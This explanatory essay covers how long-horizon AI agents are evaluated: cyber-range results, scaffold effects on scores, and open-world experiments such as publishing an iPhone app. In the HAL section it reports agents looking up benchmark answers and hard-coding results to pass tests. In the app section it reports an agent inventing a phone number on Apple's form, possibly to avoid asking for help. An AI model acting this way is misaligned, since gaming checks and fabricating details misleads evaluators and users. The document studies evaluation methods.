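# Standardising long-horizon evaluations of AI agents: cost, realism and agreement between evaluators

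## How AI agents are evaluated, and by whom

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading their output. Evaluating an agent means giving it a task under known conditions, letting it work, and judging how far it got. An evaluator is any organisation that runs such tests and reports the results, whether or not it built the agent. AI companies use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, governments use them to judge how worried they should be, and buyers use them to choose between products.

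Until recently, most tests of language models were quizzes. The best models now score so high on many of them that the scores no longer separate one model from another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards long-horizon tasks, which take a skilled person hours or more and an agent many dependent steps. These tasks resemble real work more closely, but they cost far more to run and are hard to repeat. Evaluators have not settled on one way of running them, and they can disagree even about a quiz. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic published a score of 65% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. A long task has many more settings to disagree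 about, as a comparison of GPQA Diamond with a simulated cyber-attack shows.

### A quiz question and a network attack

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web, and the Diamond set keeps only those that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. On the larger set of 448 questions from which these come, experts scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour online on average.

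One question in GPQA, a multiple-choice test, is which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states with given lifetimes. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, estimate that uncertainty, and pick the option that exceeds it. The test takes little work to run. A program sends the model each question with its options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, then finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the key. Each question is answered independently of the others, and the score is the share of correct letters. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the page for one public version of the test, reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.1 took about two minutes to answer all 198 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took under five minutes, and Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes to answer 197 of them.

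The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a company's network rather than just use a single technique. The evaluation has seven parts that an evaluator must choose or build, and changing any of them can change the result.

The first is the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion for having reached it. Here the end state is that the agent has obtained sensitive data from a protected internal database. To get there, the agent must map the network, break into machines, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps form a chain, so an agent that gets stuck on one may never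 reach the later ones.

The agent acts in an environment, here a virtual network of about 20 machines on four subnets, plus an attacker's computer running Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with hacking tools. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. AISI used a plain ReAct scaffold, in which the model repeatedly reasons about what to do, issues a command and reads the output. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. Chen and colleagues note that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

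A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The token budget is the most text an agent may read and write in one run, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the price of a run of that length as roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices. Runs of the same model end differently, so AISI makes several, ten for most recent models. The grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, decides whether a run succeeded. For The Last Ones, a program checks which milestones the agent has reached.

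The human baseline puts the score on a scale people can understand. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, but this is not a measured time, so the figure is less certain than it sounds. In a separate collection of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and relied on estimates for the rest.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both versions had the same product name, so a table that lists results by name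 alone would show two quite different scores for one model without explaining the difference.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that on every completed run, both OpenAI models broke into a network that was better defended than AISI's earlier ones and had no deliberately planted way in. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The same article describes a fault that shows how much results depend on the test environment. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started from a better position than AISI had intended.

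### Five levels of evaluation

GPQA Diamond and The Last Ones are two points on a longer scale. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues order evaluations from cheap and automatic to rich and laborious, with roughly five levels so far.

1. Question-and-answer tests, such as GPQA. They are easy to grade, and the best models are close to exhausting them.
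2. Open-ended chat tests, such as WildBench, in which the model writes a free reply to a prompt or takes part in a short exchange.
3. Agent tests that record only the outcome, such as SWE-bench. The agent repairs a fault in a real software project and a program runs tests on the repaired code. How the agent got there plays no part in the score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the people who maintain such projects do not accept most of the solutions that pass.
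4. Agent tests with log analysis, such as those behind the time-horizon estimates of METR, a research non-profit. Evaluators also read the record of what the agent did, which can expose errors, or cheating that a pass mark would hide.
5. Open-world evaluations: long tasks in a real or nearly real setting, run once or a few times and judged mainly by reading the record. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into machine instructions, until it could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The attempt cost about $20,000.

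The boundaries between levels are not strict. Kapoor and colleagues, who founded a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly, define such evaluations by five loose criteria: a real setting, a task that would take a person days or weeks, very few tasks, permission for people to intervene when the agent hits an obstacle, and judgement by close reading of logs. The Last Ones is a single task of about two and a half working days, but its network is simulated and a program counts the steps. It therefore fits better on the fourth level, where Kapoor and colleagues also place AISI's analysis of agents' transcripts. Carlini's compiler does not meet every criterion either, because the agents worked in a sealed-off environment.

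The fifth level has disadvantages compared with the first. A single attempt at a compiler can show that the task is possible, but not how often the agent would succeed, and another evaluator cannot easily repeat it.

### The evaluators and what they need to know

Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Much of the disagreement about standards arises because these organisations want results for different reasons.

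Developers test their own models before release. They need to know the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities, because they may add safeguards that make it refuse certain requests if it proves very capable at hacking or biology. They also publish scores in their launch announcements to compare their models with others. Government institutes such as AISI need to know both the upper limit and the trend, since they advise on what an attacker might soon be able to do. METR, best known for the 50% time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time), mainly wants to compare models across years. Epoch AI runs tests so that researchers, developers and decision-makers can compare models and follow trends. University groups often work on the methods themselves. Kapoor and colleagues, who come from universities, government, civil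 society and industry, want early warning of new abilities and want to give companies a better idea of which jobs agents could soon take on.

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but finding out what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AISI runs both kinds of evaluation. On its shorter cyber tasks, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. To find out how far an attack could go on The Last Ones, it allows 40 times as many tokens.

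A firm wondering if an agent could handle its customer complaints learns little from either figure. It needs to know how the agent typically performs under the firm's own conditions, including how often it fails.

Outside evaluators can also face short deadlines and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, NPR reports. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. GPT-6 Astra's runs on AISI's harder network typically lasted nearly two days each, so an evaluator with four days would have little time to repeat one if something broke. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

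### What a score can be valid for

Researchers use "validity" to mean several different good qualities of a test. The Last Ones is a good example for distinguishing three of them.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. The Last Ones is meant to measure skill at carrying out a long cyber-attack unaided. When a model stalls at step 16, though, AISI cannot tell from the step count whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan, and these weaknesses have different remedies.

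Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a test match those in which the system will be used. The simulated network has no security staff, few of the usual defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It is a poor match for a bank's network but a much better one for that of a small, unguarded firm. AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, such as whether a model that finishes The Last Ones, a simulated network, can also get through other networks. AISI's limited evidence suggests that it may not. The checkpoint that finished The Last Ones in April failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part rather than in the industrial machinery.

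A test can have ecological validity without external validity, or the reverse. A perfect replica of one company, with its real defenders on shift, would match the conditions of use but might still reveal little about other companies. An artificial puzzle might predict real break-ins fairly well. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, Kapoor and colleagues say that multiple-choice tests have low construct validity because people rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model, which is a complaint about ecological validity under the definitions above.

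### Three aims in conflict

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, has published guidance for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its three aims for test design are comparability, external validity (which in this guidance includes matching the conditions of use) and cost control. It is hard to achieve all three. If AISI added live defenders to The Last Ones, the test would look more like a real attack, but each run would cost more and the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. If it instead cut the budget to 2.5 million tokens, it could afford many more runs and compare many more models, but the results would understate the abilities of the newest models, which gain most from large budgets.

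There are three views on what to standardise, each based on a different choice among these aims. The first is that evaluators should rely on cheap automated tests and run every model in the same scaffold, so that differences in scores reflect differences between models. The second is that they should spend their money on a few long, realistic evaluations, even though nobody will be able to repeat them exactly. The third is that each evaluator should choose the set-up that suits its question, and that the standard should require a full report of what it did.

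## The case for cheap tests run under one fixed scaffold

Supporters of cheap, uniform testing point out that when two agents get different scores, the cause may be the model or its scaffold, the software around it. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a question from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures how well models call tools. The question asked for the current headmistress of the school attended by the head coach of the most successful team in Olympic women's football. They ran the model in two scaffolds with the same search tools and live web. In BFCL's own scaffold, the agent stopped after three of its 20 permitted steps and answered that it did not know. In the other, it found the right name in five steps.

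BFCL's prompt tells the model to reply "I do not know" if it does not know the answer, and the scaffold accepts that reply as final. The other scaffold includes a worked example of a multi-step search and lets the agent finish only by calling a special answer tool. The comparison shows that the failure in BFCL's scaffold was not due to the model alone, but not which difference mattered, because the scaffolds also differ in other ways.

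### The argument for holding everything else fixed

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that this problem calls for a common standard. Pengyu Zhu is the first author of both this position paper and the UniACE paper, and UniACE largely implements the position paper's proposals.

1. An agent's score comes from a whole system: the model, the scaffold and the environment.
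2. Scaffolds and environments vary between benchmarks and evaluators, and they change scores for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.
3. One can credit a difference in scores to the model only by holding the rest of the system constant.
4. So anyone who wants to compare models must run them all in the same scaffold and environment.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. For the second, Zhu and colleagues describe how each part of a scaffold can change a result. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict parser records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call. When the record of a long task outgrows the model's context window, some scaffolds discard the oldest messages, perhaps including a fact that the agent needs later, while others summarise them or store them for retrieval. BFCL's standard prompt has about 200 words and mostly specifies an output format,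 whereas the prompt of smolagents, an open-source agent framework, has about 2,000 and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. The API provider matters too, because Microsoft's Azure service may block a request that OpenAI's own API accepts.

The third premise follows the logic of a controlled experiment. Engineers compare two wings in the same wind tunnel rather than on two different aircraft, even though a tunnel does not reproduce real flight.

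Zhu and colleagues intend their standard only for comparing how much models contribute within a fixed scaffold. They treat which finished product works best as a separate question. Companies would remain free to build whatever they liked around their models, and the standard would be of little use to a buyer choosing between two coding products.

The argument also has a gap, because the third premise makes a fixed scaffold necessary for crediting the model with a score, but not sufficient. If a scaffold suits one model better than another, their scores will reflect that fit even when both run under identical conditions.

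### What to fix and what to leave free

Under the proposal, benchmark designers supply the tasks, tools and environment. Each task needs a success criterion that can be checked automatically, such as an exact answer, an expected sequence of tool calls or the final state of a database. The environment must have a version number and reset to the same starting state after every run. These rules would exclude most open-world evaluations, which have no fixed starting state and depend on people reading the logs.

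The framework also calls every model through the same interface, stores memory in the same format, and issues and parses tool calls in the same way. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents as the reference scaffold. They would also allow custom scaffolds that keep the same interface, memory format and handling of tool calls, and they say that scores from these would remain directly comparable. This seems to conflict with their own argument, because these requirements don't cover the prompt or the planning procedure, which they had just named as causes of variation.

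They want to standardise measurement too. Benchmarks would share a few exactly defined metrics and a common list of failure types. Every benchmark would use the same language model to judge answers that a program cannot grade. UniACE offers some support for this. On 300 sampled runs, three candidate judges agreed with human labels almost as closely as two human annotators agreed with each other.

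Evaluators would report steps, tokens and time alongside accuracy, and would call one model strictly better only if it did better on all four measures. That would leave many pairs of models unranked. On a set of lateral-thinking puzzles in UniACE, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 32% and GPT-5-mini 27%, but Gemini used 34 times as many input tokens, so neither would count as strictly better.

A standard for such a fast-moving field will soon need changing, so Zhu and colleagues propose numbered releases. Evaluators would label each score with its release number and would not directly compare scores from different releases. They say that MLPerf, a set of tests for computing hardware, handles its updates this way. Revisions would go through public proposals and comment periods, and each would have to address a documented fault. No organisation currently has the authority to run such a process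 for agents.

Numbered releases keep comparisons consistent within each release but break continuity between releases. METR, for example, would have to re-run old models after each release to keep its trend line, which would be possible only if companies still offered those models.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

To show that a shared scaffold is practicable, the position paper cites the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). Sayash Kapoor also led the work on open-world evaluations, which contrast with cheap tests run under a fixed scaffold. Before HAL, models were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks the team chose had results for four or more of the models it tested in the same scaffold.

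HAL standardises less than Zhu and colleagues would. Its software starts the virtual machines, passes tasks to the agent, records every call to the model, adds up the cost and grades the answers. Almost any agent will work if it offers one function that takes a task and returns an answer, so evaluators can vary the model, the scaffold and the benchmark separately. For most benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold designed for that kind of task. On three of them, they also tried a generalist scaffold they had built with smolagents.

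"Holistic Agent Leaderboard" reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The total cost was about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, compared with roughly $85 for a full-length run of Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. Using hundreds of machines at once cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. But the budget covered only a single run of most configurations, so most of the results have no error bars.

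Higher reasoning effort often failed to improve accuracy, a result that attracted attention because it runs against a common assumption. The team compared lower and higher effort in four models, across various scaffolds and benchmarks, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. That count is also close to an even split of 18, and most configurations ran once. The data support the claim that extra reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models at these settings, but not that it harmed them.

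Kapoor and colleagues learned more from the agents' logs than from their scores. They searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find specified kinds of behaviour. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents had found the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents in a flight-booking test sometimes charged the wrong credit card, which the test penalises no more than declining to answer. The team checked samples of Docent's findings by hand and found that 87% to 100% were correct, but did not measure how many cases Docent had missed.

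The team also found failures in the logs that had little to do with the models. In 56% of failed AssistantBench runs, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, compared with 2% of successful runs. In TAU-bench, a customer-service test, the official scaffold included examples from the test itself. The team discovered this after spending about $1,000 on runs and discarded the results. If everyone used one scaffold, a single repair would fix everyone's results, but a fault like this would also distort everyone's results until someone noticed it.

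### Seven benchmarks in the same scaffold

UniACE comes closer to what the position paper proposes. It moved seven existing benchmarks into one scaffold, kept their success criteria, and made more than 400,000 runs with 15 models. It then compared the new scores with those originally reported for the benchmarks.

Of the 46 task scores in the main comparison, 24 rose and 22 fell under the new scaffold, with a median change of about 16 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 37% to 63% on a database test. The original scaffold had required actions in a particular text format that the model often got wrong, while the new one used structured tool calls. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much newer model, fell from 81% to 46% on the retail part of τ²-bench, a later version of TAU-bench. The effect is therefore not limited to old models with weak tool use.

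Some rankings changed too. On the retail part of the original TAU-bench, GPT-4o scored 61% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20%. In the common scaffold, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher, with 56% to GPT-4o's 29%.

Safety scores also changed under the new scaffold. On Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often an agent behaves safely, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 31% to 21% and Qwen2.5 72B from 37% to 23%. After reading the logs, the team suggests that the new scaffold let more actions execute. Some agents may have looked safe under the original scaffold because their unsafe commands failed.

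These figures do not isolate the effect of the scaffold. The original scores came from earlier publications, so changes in the models or the graders may have contributed to the differences. Moving a benchmark could also mean rebuilding its tools. In an online-shopping test, the team replaced a browser with three simple functions, and Llama 2 70B rose from 6% to 55%. The database test is a cleaner comparison because the team kept the tools' behaviour and the grading rule the same.

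### Live web pages and snapshots

Web search tasks are harder to run in a fixed environment because pages change. UniACE compares live searches with searches of snapshots, which are saved collections of pages, on two benchmarks. The table gives the original score, then the scores in the common scaffold with each kind of source.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Common scaffold, live web | Common scaffold, snapshot |
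|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search, Qwen3-30B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research, GPT-4o mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores were 7 to 38 points higher with snapshots than on the live web. Some of the failures on the live web were due to the websites, according to the logs. In one BFCL task, the agent had to name China's richest person in April 2025. It gave the wrong name because a search result carried an outdated ranking. In another, a school's website blocked the agent from the only pages that contained the answer. Someone who saw only the scores would have attributed both failures to the model.

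The snapshots also made the task easier, so an unstable web can't explain the whole gap. The team built them from the benchmarks' own reference sources and cleaned up the text. In the example about China's richest person, the saved record contained the answer in 176 characters, while a single live encyclopaedia page had about 13,000, many of them from menus. Finding the right page among bad ones and extracting a fact from it is much of what a research agent has to do. Zhu and colleagues warn that the gaps are not causal estimates of the effect of a changing web.

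A snapshot can also preserve a benchmark's doubtful assumptions. One BFCL question asks for the spouse of the mayor of the fighter Jon Jones's home town. Jones has ties to both Rochester and Endicott, in New York State. Rochester was the home town in both the answer key and the snapshot, so the agent that used the snapshot passed. The other agent used live search, which led it to Endicott. It found no record of that mayor's spouse and failed the task, although its reading of the question was reasonable.

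### Whether one scaffold is fair to every model

The case for a common scaffold depends on whether changing the scaffold would change every model's score by the same amount. If so, the difference between two models' scores is the same in every scaffold. Otherwise, the evaluator has measured only which model does better in the scaffold used.

SWE-bench Verified Mini consists of 50 faults in real software projects. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues ran it in their generalist scaffold and in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for fixing such faults.

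| Model | Generalist scaffold | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 50% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 46% |
| o3 | 0% | 46% |

An evaluator who used only SWE-Agent would conclude that Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini were equally good at repairing software, while one who used only the generalist scaffold would find Claude seven times as good. Both would have held the scaffold fixed, as the argument requires. o3's score of zero looks more like an incompatibility than a lack of skill, although the published figures are not enough to confirm this. The generalist scaffold uses smolagents, the framework that the position paper recommends as its reference.

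Specialised scaffolds can also favour particular models. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42% to 37% with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, but lost by 32% to 40% with another scaffold, Browser-Use. Most results come from single runs, so gaps of this size could be partly due to chance, but the pattern extends to other models. Every Claude configuration scored higher with Browser-Use, while GPT-5, o3 and both versions of o4-mini scored at least 10 percentage points higher with SeeAct.

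Zhu and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they reject commercial agents such as Claude Code as a standard. They do so because companies design these products around their own models and often fine-tune the models to match, which would put a rival's model at a disadvantage. But if companies train models for particular scaffolds, a third-party scaffold will also be more familiar to some models than to others, and can give those models an advantage even though it isn't designed to favour any company. UniACE makes a more modest claim. It treats the common scaffold as an explicit, reproducible condition of the test that still affects the results.

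Some settings cannot be held fixed across models. In HAL, "high" reasoning effort meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI does not disclose what "high" means for its models. The model served under a given name can also change. One provider began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the new version was released.

This evidence supports using several fixed scaffolds and reporting the score in each. If one model leads in all of them, the lead probably comes from the model rather than the scaffold. A change in the order is also useful to know about. At HAL's prices, a second or third scaffold is affordable for short tasks.

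### The comparison with a written examination

Even if the scaffold is perfectly fair, one can object that a sealed, resettable environment is unlike the places where people use agents. Zhu and colleagues accept this, but reply that evaluation is closer to a written examination than to performance in a job. An examination cannot cover everything a candidate will meet at work, but it allows a fair comparison between candidates, and "a candidate who fails the examination is unlikely to succeed in practice".

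The first part of the reply is reasonable, because they present such tests as a complement to observing agents in use. The last claim is a prediction for which they offer no evidence, and HAL's figures count against it. People who deploy a model can choose a scaffold that suits it. A firm that tested o3 in the generalist scaffold would have seen it fail every repair, but the firm could have used SWE-Agent, where o3 completed 46% of them.

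Whether a failure would recur under a different scaffold depends on its cause. In UniACE, a language model sorted the failures of four newer models by type. For Qwen3-235B, 72% of the labels were for faulty reasoning, which a different scaffold may not fix. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 38% were for output that the scaffold could not parse and another 25% were for running out of steps. A more forgiving parser and a higher step limit might prevent many of those failures.

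The claim would be safer if it covered only models that fail in several scaffolds, with ample budgets and for reasons visible in the logs. This restriction matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. A company that picks the wrong coding model loses some money, but a government institute that takes a failed test as proof that a model cannot carry out a cyber-attack may leave people unprepared for one.

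## The case for long evaluations in realistic conditions

Supporters of long, realistic tests argue that an agent may fail a benchmark despite having the ability it tests, or pass it and then fail at the work it stands for. Kapoor and colleagues make this case in their paper on open-world evaluations, the top of their five levels. Several of them also built HAL. They regard the two methods as complementary, with benchmarks better for comparing models and open-world evaluations better for finding out what the best agents can do at all. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author, says in Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks are useful but "can't be the entire story of AI evaluation".

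### How benchmarks overstate and understate ability

The claim that benchmarks overstate ability rests on their similarity to the tasks developers use to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such training requires precise instructions and automatic grading, as benchmarks do, so a benchmark is close to a training exercise. Kapoor and colleagues mention Harbor, a leading evaluation platform that is also a training platform. Keeping the test tasks secret only partly helps, because developers may train on public tasks that closely resemble them. Scores could therefore rise faster than ability, but Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how much faster.

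Benchmarks understate ability partly because their designers can't afford to repeat a $20,000 experiment hundreds of times, so they choose shorter tasks and smaller budgets. Benchmarks also count it as a failure when an agent is stopped by an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested, such as a website's request limit or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A person could clear the obstacle and let the agent continue, but only if there are a few runs to watch rather than hundreds.

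Benchmarks usually report average performance, but Kapoor and colleagues want to know the upper limit of what agents can do. They argue that an ability that now requires a large budget and some human help may soon be cheap and common. A government or company that learns of it early has time to prepare.

They also argue that a single task is easier to repair than a benchmark. When a benchmark has a fault, its designers must release a new version and re-run the old models, which can take months. An evaluator with a single task can find the fault in a rehearsal and fix it before the real run. Sandboxes are also getting harder to build, because they have to challenge better agents and keep them from cheating, so using the real environment can be less work than imitating it. In Project Vend, for example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real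 customers and stock.

### Publishing an iPhone app

The first experiment in the team's CRUX project tested whether an agent could write an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team asked for a simple app because they were mainly interested in the steps after the programming. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, complete Apple's questionnaires and deal with its reviewers. The team defined success as getting the app published. They also counted how often people had to step in, and separated unavoidable interventions from those due to the agent's limitations.

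The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that supports long-running tasks and can operate a browser. It had a virtual Mac with very broad permissions and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Kapoor and colleagues made few changes to the scaffold. They added a second agent to check the main agent's output, and had the scaffold wake the main agent every 5 minutes instead of every 30. Two rehearsals, which stopped short of contacting Apple, exposed faults in the set-up. Preparation took about eight hours of human work and $50.

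The team also told the agent that it was being evaluated. Models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the evaluation. Telling the agent also let the team explain that they would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

The agent took 45 minutes to build an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went on sale in the App Store. During those ten days, the agent made two errors.

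While waiting, the agent could not find the login details the team had given it and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier details. The agent then found a stored key in its expected place and used it to keep checking the app's status. Of the five interventions, the team blamed only this one on the agent. The others arose from Apple's rules, such as a ban on software clicking through two-factor login, or from the infrastructure, including a crash of OpenClaw.

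The other error led to no intervention because nobody noticed it until the team read the logs later. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking. The team suspects that the agent may have done this to avoid a visible request for help, since it had been told that they were counting. If so, telling an agent about the test can change how it behaves, even if its successes are still genuine.

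The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent began handing these checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The $1,000 is therefore a poor estimate of what a spammer would pay for each app. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, because others might use the same method to submit apps in bulk.

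The result shows that an agent could get a simple app published with very little help. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so we can't tell from it how an agent would respond to a rejection. Their review was a very realistic test but a lenient one, since they approved the app despite a false contact number, a sound switch that did nothing and badly formatted screenshots.

### The C compiler and the need to say what a test measures

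Carlini's $20,000 compiler shows how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same run. After two weeks, it passed 99% of a standard set of compiler tests and could compile the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Once the compiler had grown to about 100,000 lines, fixes to one part began to break others. One user reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", traditionally a beginner's first program.

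Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert work done in days, while critics saw it as something no engineer would want to use. Kapoor and colleagues blame much of this disagreement on the lack of a stated aim. The compiler is good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can write software fit for everyday use.

A long task can be well-specified rather than open-ended. Carlini's agents improved the compiler by running tests on it. A Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100, and could also rely on tests that people had already written. These projects were much longer than a typical benchmark task, but they had the automatic feedback that, according to the argument about overstatement, makes a task easy to train for.

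### Rules for open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations and found that almost all published ones lacked something basic, such as a clear aim, a record of human help, public logs or an account of the cost. They recommend six rules:

1. State which ability the test measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how they did.
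3. Treat the analysis of the logs as a main result, and publish the logs so that others can check it.
4. Monitor the agent while it works, for example with a second agent that flags anything unusual.
5. Rehearse first, to find faults in the scaffold and in the criteria for success.
6. Report the cost, and if possible how performance changes with the budget.

The rule about human help is hard to apply because whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the purpose of the test. In the app experiment, the team did not count Apple's two-factor login against the agent. That is reasonable for measuring the agent's skill, but the login matters if the aim is to warn Apple about spam, because a spammer's agent would also need a person to get past it. One person could help with many apps, so the warning is still valid, but "almost autonomous" means something different for each purpose.

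Log analysis has limits too. The log of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than anyone can read, and a language model that searches it may miss things. This is one reason to publish the logs.

### Open-ended research as a test

For its second experiment, the CRUX team chose a task without an automatic grader. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether agents could produce research good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The team obtained two papers that had been submitted to the conference but were not yet public. They gave an agent the main question of each paper and had the researchers who wrote that paper review the agent's work. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

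One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. It again worked in OpenClaw, with full web access.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

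Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to find where the work went wrong. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on a method after five. Both agents could ask other AI systems for reviews. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

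A pass mark would show none of this. A benchmark of research engineering might well have given these agents high scores, because engineering was the part they did well. The experiment is useful mainly because it separates engineering skill from judgement about which experiments are worth running.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success, however, because a better scaffold might have prevented it. A bug in OpenClaw forced the team to reset the agent 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered, because the run with more resets showed the same failings as the other. But both runs had resets, and one of the failings was that the agents stopped following earlier instructions, as an agent that keeps losing context might.

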